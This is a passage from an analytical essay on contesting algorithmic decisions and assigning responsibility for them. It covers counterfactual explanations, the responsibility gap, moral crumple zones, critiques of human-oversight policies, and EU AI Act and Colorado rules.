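The second kind of evidence is a mistake in the data. If an applicant can prove that her file is wrong, and the model would approve her with the right data, her refusal is epistemically contestable. This argument assumes that the model is otherwise correct, which the bank can hardly deny without admitting that it should not be using the model. To make the argument, she has to see her data and know how the correction would change the model's output. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people try a limited number of alternative inputs. The man whose SCHUFA file had the wrong date for his move could then have found out whether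 it was worth paying for a certificate.

The third kind, called overruling evidence, consists of relevant facts that the model does not use at all. A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating may have handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The man with €300,000 in savings and a mediocre credit score also has such evidence. Both can appeal to the principle that one should judge on all the available evidence, without having to show that the model made a mistake with the data it had.

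Freiesleben and colleagues support that principle with a proof that the best possible decisions with extra evidence involve no more mistakes, on average, than the best possible decisions without it. This holds if both kinds of mistake count equally, but a bank with a higher threshold for lending needs a version that weights them differently. Suppose a bank requires a 0.9 probability of repayment and has 100 applicants. Half are certain to repay and half have a probability of 0.88, but the bank cannot tell them apart. Their average is 0.94, so it lends to all of them and makes six bad loans. If it then learns which applicants are riskier, it refuses those 50, and its mistakes rise from six to 44 because 44 of them would have repaid. But a threshold of 0.9 implies that a bad loan is nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, so the total harm falls from 54 to 44. The new evidence helps the bank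 by its own standards, even though 44 people are refused loans they would have repaid.

Applicants will submit only evidence that helps them, and a loan officer has to allow for this. He also has no model for how much €300,000 should change a probability, so he and the applicant must argue about it. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that their account works best when both sides want the right answer. It does not settle who should provide the evidence, or who should mediate, when a company would rather not know it.

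### Asking the model questions

Huang and Grote think the two sides are usually opponents, and they propose a less demanding standard. On their definition, a decision is contestable if the person has information she can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. That information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. By this standard, the German applicant who would have done better by asking for 38 more may well have grounds for a review, even though the clash does not prove the refusal was wrong.

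But the person needs the right explanation, and most decisions have many true ones. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. It could be true both that a better test result would have got him an interview and that more work experience would have. The explanation about work experience might help him get the next job, but only the one about the test helps him argue that employers rejected him for his illness. He must still show that the illness lowered his result and did not affect his work. An employer that chooses which explanation to give will probably prefer the one about work experience.

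Sometimes changing a single characteristic doesn't reveal discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone looking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of changes. With *n* yes-or-no characteristics that should not matter, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is three for two characteristics but 1,023 for ten.

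Such tests can also miss discrimination. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use nationality, so changing a foreign applicant's nationality to Dutch would not have changed her score. No explanation of her case would have revealed the bias, which the city found by comparing groups.

Explanations are also an inefficient way to find simple errors. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would notice the error if the explanation mentioned that ratio, but it might mention something else. The bank could much more easily show her the data and ask whether they are right.

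They conclude that people should be able to put their own questions to a model, several times, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen other challenges. Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test, but a good case worker would. The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. So the case worker would also have to choose which of the 1,023 combinations to ask about, with perhaps ten questions available.

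All this costs money, and it may help well-off applicants most, since they can most easily adjust their finances once they know what the model rewards. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this cost is acceptable. Some critics would drop individual explanations and have independent bodies test models for safety, as regulators do with medicines. Those bodies could find faults that no applicant would see, but Yaojun would still need someone he could tell about his thalassaemia.

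## Who should answer for the decision?

Suppose Yaojun does tell his doctor about his thalassaemia. The doctor sticks with the model's prediction and prescribes iron tablets, which make him ill. The doctor points out that the model is right 95% of the time. The hospital says the doctor made the decision, and the company that built the model says it sold a tool for advising doctors. All three may be telling the truth, and Yaojun still doesn't know who owes him an explanation or who should pay for his treatment.

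### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, so the maker is responsible for a bad design and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine takes its rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

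This argument works better for a single output than for a system as a whole. The tax office could not foresee that its model would flag the plumber. But it could know from testing that the model would wrongly flag about 980 of every 10,000 taxpayers, so by using the model, it chose to inspect about that many honest people without knowing which ones. Similarly, a company that sells 10,000 kettles knowing that 100 will catch fire cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones would.

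The philosopher Deborah Johnson gave a similar reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to design and adopt a technology and divide responsibility for it, and that complexity alone does not create one. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) takes the same view of government. Since algorithms are not conscious, she places responsibility with the companies that provide them and the public bodies and officials that buy and use them.

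Matthias has a better case when no test had revealed the error. Amsterdam's developers did not expect their corrected model to be biased against women in the pilot, and it would be harsh to blame them for the first wrongful flags. The city would have deserved blame if it had seen the results and carried on. But people can owe an explanation or compensation without deserving blame. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for a bite even if he took every precaution.

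Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the gap is really at least four problems:

- In a culpability gap, something goes wrong and nobody is fairly to blame. This is closest to what Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in what happened. The police manager who sent a team to a street because "the system" predicted burglaries was in this position.
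- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, like the students whose visas the State Department revoked.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system don't know what they ought to do to prevent harm, or have no motive to do it. In Allegheny County, it was apparently nobody's job to ask why screeners kept overruling scores that were too low.

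A remedy for one gap may not help with the others. If the hospital compensates Yaojun, his doctor still can't explain the prediction, and even a perfect explanation would not determine who pays.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control". They say the system should respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Such a person is hard to name at the Dutch police station, because nobody there understood both the model and what happened to its forecasts.

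### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also hold people accountable for mistakes they had little to do with. Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

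One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the plane to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height. Popular accounts of both accidents focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she thinks these accounts overlook how designers and managers made those mistakes likely.

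The light at Three Mile Island and the words "high risk" on the tax inspector's screen both meant something narrower than their readers supposed. If investigators asked only why the inspector pursued the plumber, they would overlook whoever designed the screen.

The care coordinators at naviHealth may have been in a crumple zone. If former employees are right about the 1% target, the company attributes to the coordinators clinical judgement they were not free to exercise.

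The Dutch intelligence officers were in the opposite position. They controlled the advice, but the blame for it would have fallen on the system or on the managers who followed it. The Kentucky judges also seem to have gained some protection from official recommendations. Busuioc cites research by Mary Cummings suggesting that automated tools can act as "moral buffers", which let people give up responsibility for a decision. The same person may be shielded from blame when she follows an output and blamed when she departs from it, as a radiologist may be with a marked scan.

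### The case against relying on oversight

Many governments have responded to doubts about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies help to legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using.

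Part of the evidence for the first fault comes from an experiment by Green and Chen, as described by Busuioc. When lay participants were given an algorithm's risk assessments of criminal defendants, they raised their predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants were also poor at judging how well the algorithm performed.

The second fault is that an agency can use human review to excuse buying a doubtful model. The agency requires an official to review each output, and when critics object to the model's errors, it answers that the official will catch them. When the official misses one, the agency and the company that sold the model can both blame the official. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court also relied on human review to catch a model's errors, when it listed five doubts about COMPAS and left judges to allow for them.

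*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) criticises that ruling on similar grounds, arguing that human supervision cannot make up for an unfit tool. For example, doctors use a formula called MELD to decide which patients with liver disease most urgently need a transplant. Its developers relied on several studies that either did not report patients' sex or included about 70% men. A later study found that women had a 19% higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score. A surgeon could not have discovered this difference by examining one woman's score.

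People can also make a tool worse. The author of the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item scored questionnaire, wanted to help doctors see which patients needed closer observation while taking opioid painkillers, but doctors have used it to refuse the drugs to people in severe pain. One item raises a woman's score if she was sexually abused before adolescence, but doesn't raise a man's. *Supervising Automated Decisions* objects that such a policy burdens a woman for what somebody else did to her, when no choice of hers could have avoided the burden. A doctor can't meet this objection by checking that the questionnaire is filled in correctly, so somebody has to deal with it before doctors start using the tool.

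Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision, and show evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The justification would then have to be open to public review and approved by a democratic body.

Oversight sometimes works, as it did with Allegheny's underestimated scores and in the Colorado trial. Green can accept both findings, since he asks for this kind of evidence. But researchers could gather it only because agencies were already using the tools. If agencies had to wait for such evidence before using a tool, they might never get it, so Green's rule needs an exception for limited trials.

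Approval in advance can also miss problems, as when Amsterdam's checks did not reveal the bias that appeared in its live pilot. An approval that expired after a year would have given the city a fixed date for reviewing the system again.

Other researchers would rather repair oversight than rely on approval. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), say an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Most of these depend on the employer, so their position is closer to Green's than it first appears. But Green's proposal cannot replace an overseer's knowledge of the individual case, since a legislature that approves a medical model knows nothing about Yaojun's blood.

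### Duties inside a public body

Busuioc divides responsibility within government by job. Managers who adopt a system must choose one that still lets officials give citizens reasons, have it independently vetted, keep monitoring it and train their staff. Officials who make individual decisions answer for the outcomes, and if they rely on the system, they must understand roughly how it works and how it fails. Developers should test for fairness and transparency as well as accuracy, and state openly which values they have traded off against each other. She regards designers as policy-makers in effect, which fairly describes whoever chose among Amsterdam's four measures of wrongful flags.

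Busuioc argues that an agency cannot hand its duty to give reasons to a contractor, and that an agency that buys a secret model loses much of its ability to perform that duty. Agencies can often avoid this loss by using a simpler model. COMPAS uses 137 features to predict reoffending, but Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three features, which a judge could explain to a defendant in a minute, predicted it as well.

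Her demands on individual officials are in tension with her own warning that a human in the loop may be a "hollow check". Officials can't learn how a secret system fails, and they usually can't refuse to use it. It seems fair to hold them to these duties only if their managers have done their part.

Managers also decide how much time inspectors have to check the model's predictions. The tax model flags 1,140 returns. Reviewing them takes 38 hours at two minutes each, or 570 hours at half an hour each. A manager who budgets 38 hours has decided that inspectors won't have time to read the plumber's receipts. If the tribunal questions only the inspector, it won't learn about that decision.

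### Comparing the candidates

Four conditions help to decide who should answer for a decision. The first three are information about the output, the competence to judge it, and the authority and time to depart from it. These make it fair to hold a person or body responsible. The fourth is that they face consequences for the decision, since otherwise they have less reason to take care. Someone who meets only the fourth condition is a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for a decision they were not equipped to judge or change.

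| Who interpreted the output | Information about it | Competence to judge it | Authority and time to depart from it | Exposure to consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch intelligence officers | A map and a list of variables | Knew local crime but not the model | Could drop or replace forecasts without managers noticing | Almost none, as managers credited the system |
| Radiologists | A mark or an age, without reasons | Could examine the image themselves | Full authority, but under three minutes a case in breast screening | Lawsuits, with more risk in overruling a mark |
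| Allegheny call screeners | A score without reasons, plus the family's records | Knew how to assess a report but not how the score worked | Could depart from most scores; needed a supervisor for the highest | Supervisors, but hardly the parents, who could not see the score |
| American judges | COMPAS scores without weights, or the full PSA formula | Knew the law and the case, but usually little statistics | Full authority, but often only minutes for bail | Appeals and, in some states, elections |
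| Insurers' physicians | The patient's file, and in at least one case the predicted stay | Medical training | Could approve care, but coordinators decided which cases they saw | Appeals, which few patients bring |
| SCHUFA | Everything about the score, but perhaps not the bank's threshold | Knew the statistics but not the applicant's circumstances | Could correct a score but not grant a loan | Data protection authorities and courts |
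| Amsterdam's Participation Council | A list of variables and the developers' briefings | Knew life on welfare, but had little expertise in models | Four weeks to advise, and no power to decide | None for the decision, though members might feel its effects |

Nobody in the table meets all four conditions. Radiologists in the lung department came closest, because they could look at the evidence behind a mark and had time to do so.

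A front-line professional should therefore answer for what she did with the evidence in front of her. It is reasonable to ask a radiologist whether she zoomed in on the spot, or a physician whether he opened the file. She should not have to answer for the model's error rate, or for a workload that left no time to check.

An intermediary should answer for passing the output on faithfully, which requires a record of both the output and the advice.

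The provider should answer for its claims about accuracy and for faults in the model, which usually only the provider can fix. It can't answer for facts about one patient, or for a customer who uses the score for another purpose.

The deployer appears in the table only where it also made the score, but it caused many of the gaps the table shows, including the Dutch officers' distance from the data scientists and the lack of reasons on the Allegheny screeners' screens. A deployer can demand information from the provider before it buys, train its staff and give them time, and a court can make it pay, so it is the best candidate to answer first to the person harmed. It can then try to recover the money from the provider if a fault in the model caused the harm.

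A small medical practice has little power to make a large software company explain its product, so the company should answer to the patient directly. The consequences for an insurer that wrongly refuses care must outweigh what it saves by refusing. Heavy liability might deter hospitals from using accurate tools, which would also harm patients. This risk is smaller if hospitals must also answer for harm they could have avoided by using a better tool.

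Regulators and community bodies are better suited to judging decisions than to making them. A regulator can compel a company to disclose its method and can compare thousands of cases, which no single patient or judge can do. But it does not treat the patient, so it should answer for how well it supervises. Residents should share responsibility for a model only if they had the power to stop it, and the Participation Council did not have that power.

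### The law in the European Union

Lawmakers have divided these duties in different ways. Most of the rules below make companies and public bodies answerable, while individuals such as doctors and loan officers remain subject to existing law.

| Rule | Who answers | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Market surveillance authorities | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
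| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Market surveillance authorities | From the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Tied to the same class of systems |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or seller | The injured person, in court | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have been whoever was at fault | Would have been the injured person, in court | Withdrawn |
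| Colorado's 2026 act | Developer and deployer | The attorney general, and for the deployer also the consumer | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, these duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, such as those that score individuals' credit or assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits. A burglary map like CAS, which makes forecasts about places, is probably not classed as high-risk.

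Article 14 requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A provider could meet these requirements and still sell the system to an office that allows two minutes per case. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though "support" might cover it. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when they use it to make, or help make, decisions about them. An auditor could use these logs to look for a pattern like the zeros in Allegheny's scores.

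Breaking either article can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and report the results to the authority. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to Green's proposal, but the deployer does the assessment itself, and no elected body has to approve.

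If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets her ask the deployer to explain the decision's main elements and the part the system played in it. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve the result. A bank that buys only a finished score might still argue that the credit agency is the deployer. The applicant can complain to the authority, but the Act doesn't entitle her to compensation or a new decision.

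The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which probably include most radiology tools. Article 86 will presumably be of little use until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect even if nobody was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a patient by arguing that the doctor was also at fault.

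However, one wrong prediction wouldn't be enough to support Yaojun's claim. A model sold as 95% accurate will be wrong about some patients, and a court might well find that it had worked as people were entitled to expect. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. Someone wrongly refused a loan or investigated for fraud can't use it to claim for that alone.

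The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in certain cases that a company's breach of its duties had led to an AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs claims that a deployer was careless, and the claimant usually has to prove how an opaque system caused the harm.

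### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the old law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers (Colorado's term for providers) and deployers, and required annual impact assessments. The new law drops both. Green would probably see this as a step backwards, because the state kept human review but dropped the part that made institutions examine their systems.

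The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and insurance. The developer must tell the deployer what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it is known to fail and how to review its outputs. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe in plain language, within 30 days, what part the tool played. That person can then ask to correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and to have a human reconsider the decision.

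The act defines "meaningful human review" unusually well. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The definition covers information, competence and authority, but not time. An October draft of the state's detailed rules would also have protected reviewers from steering and retaliation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The naviHealth coordinators, by their own account, had no such protection.

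A company has to offer the review only if it is "commercially reasonable". The final rules, which the state adopted on 19 November 2026, require a company to support any refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

It is hard to prove that a tool influenced a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a score or recommendation had influenced a decision-maker if she saw it and her decision matched it, unless the company showed otherwise. Some speakers at a hearing that month objected that a person may reach the same result independently, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). They have a point, since the Dane County judge usually agreed with the PSA even without seeing it. But the company is much better placed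 than a rejected applicant to show what its staff would have decided without the tool.

People can't sue under the new act, but they can sue for discrimination under older laws, and the court must then divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a woman wins $100,000, and the developer, now bankrupt, was 40% at fault. She may collect only $60,000, because the act does not make either company liable for the other's share unless existing law already does. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. The companies' contract also can't make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct, so a large developer can't use its bargaining power to pass such losses to a small customer.

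Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

He can't enforce them yet. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a court order of 27 April bars him from acting on violations of either law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement. xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to make that request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it might not make one.

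Even in full force, the act would cover few decisions like those in the seven cases, mainly those about credit. It exempts most health-care providers and health insurers, medical devices under federal oversight, and insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms. According to Mondaq, the state's law department says the act does not apply to state and local governments either. A Colorado woman whose bank refuses her a loan because of a score could ask for a human review, but a parent in Larimer County, where social workers tested the child-welfare score, could not use the act to ask about their own score.
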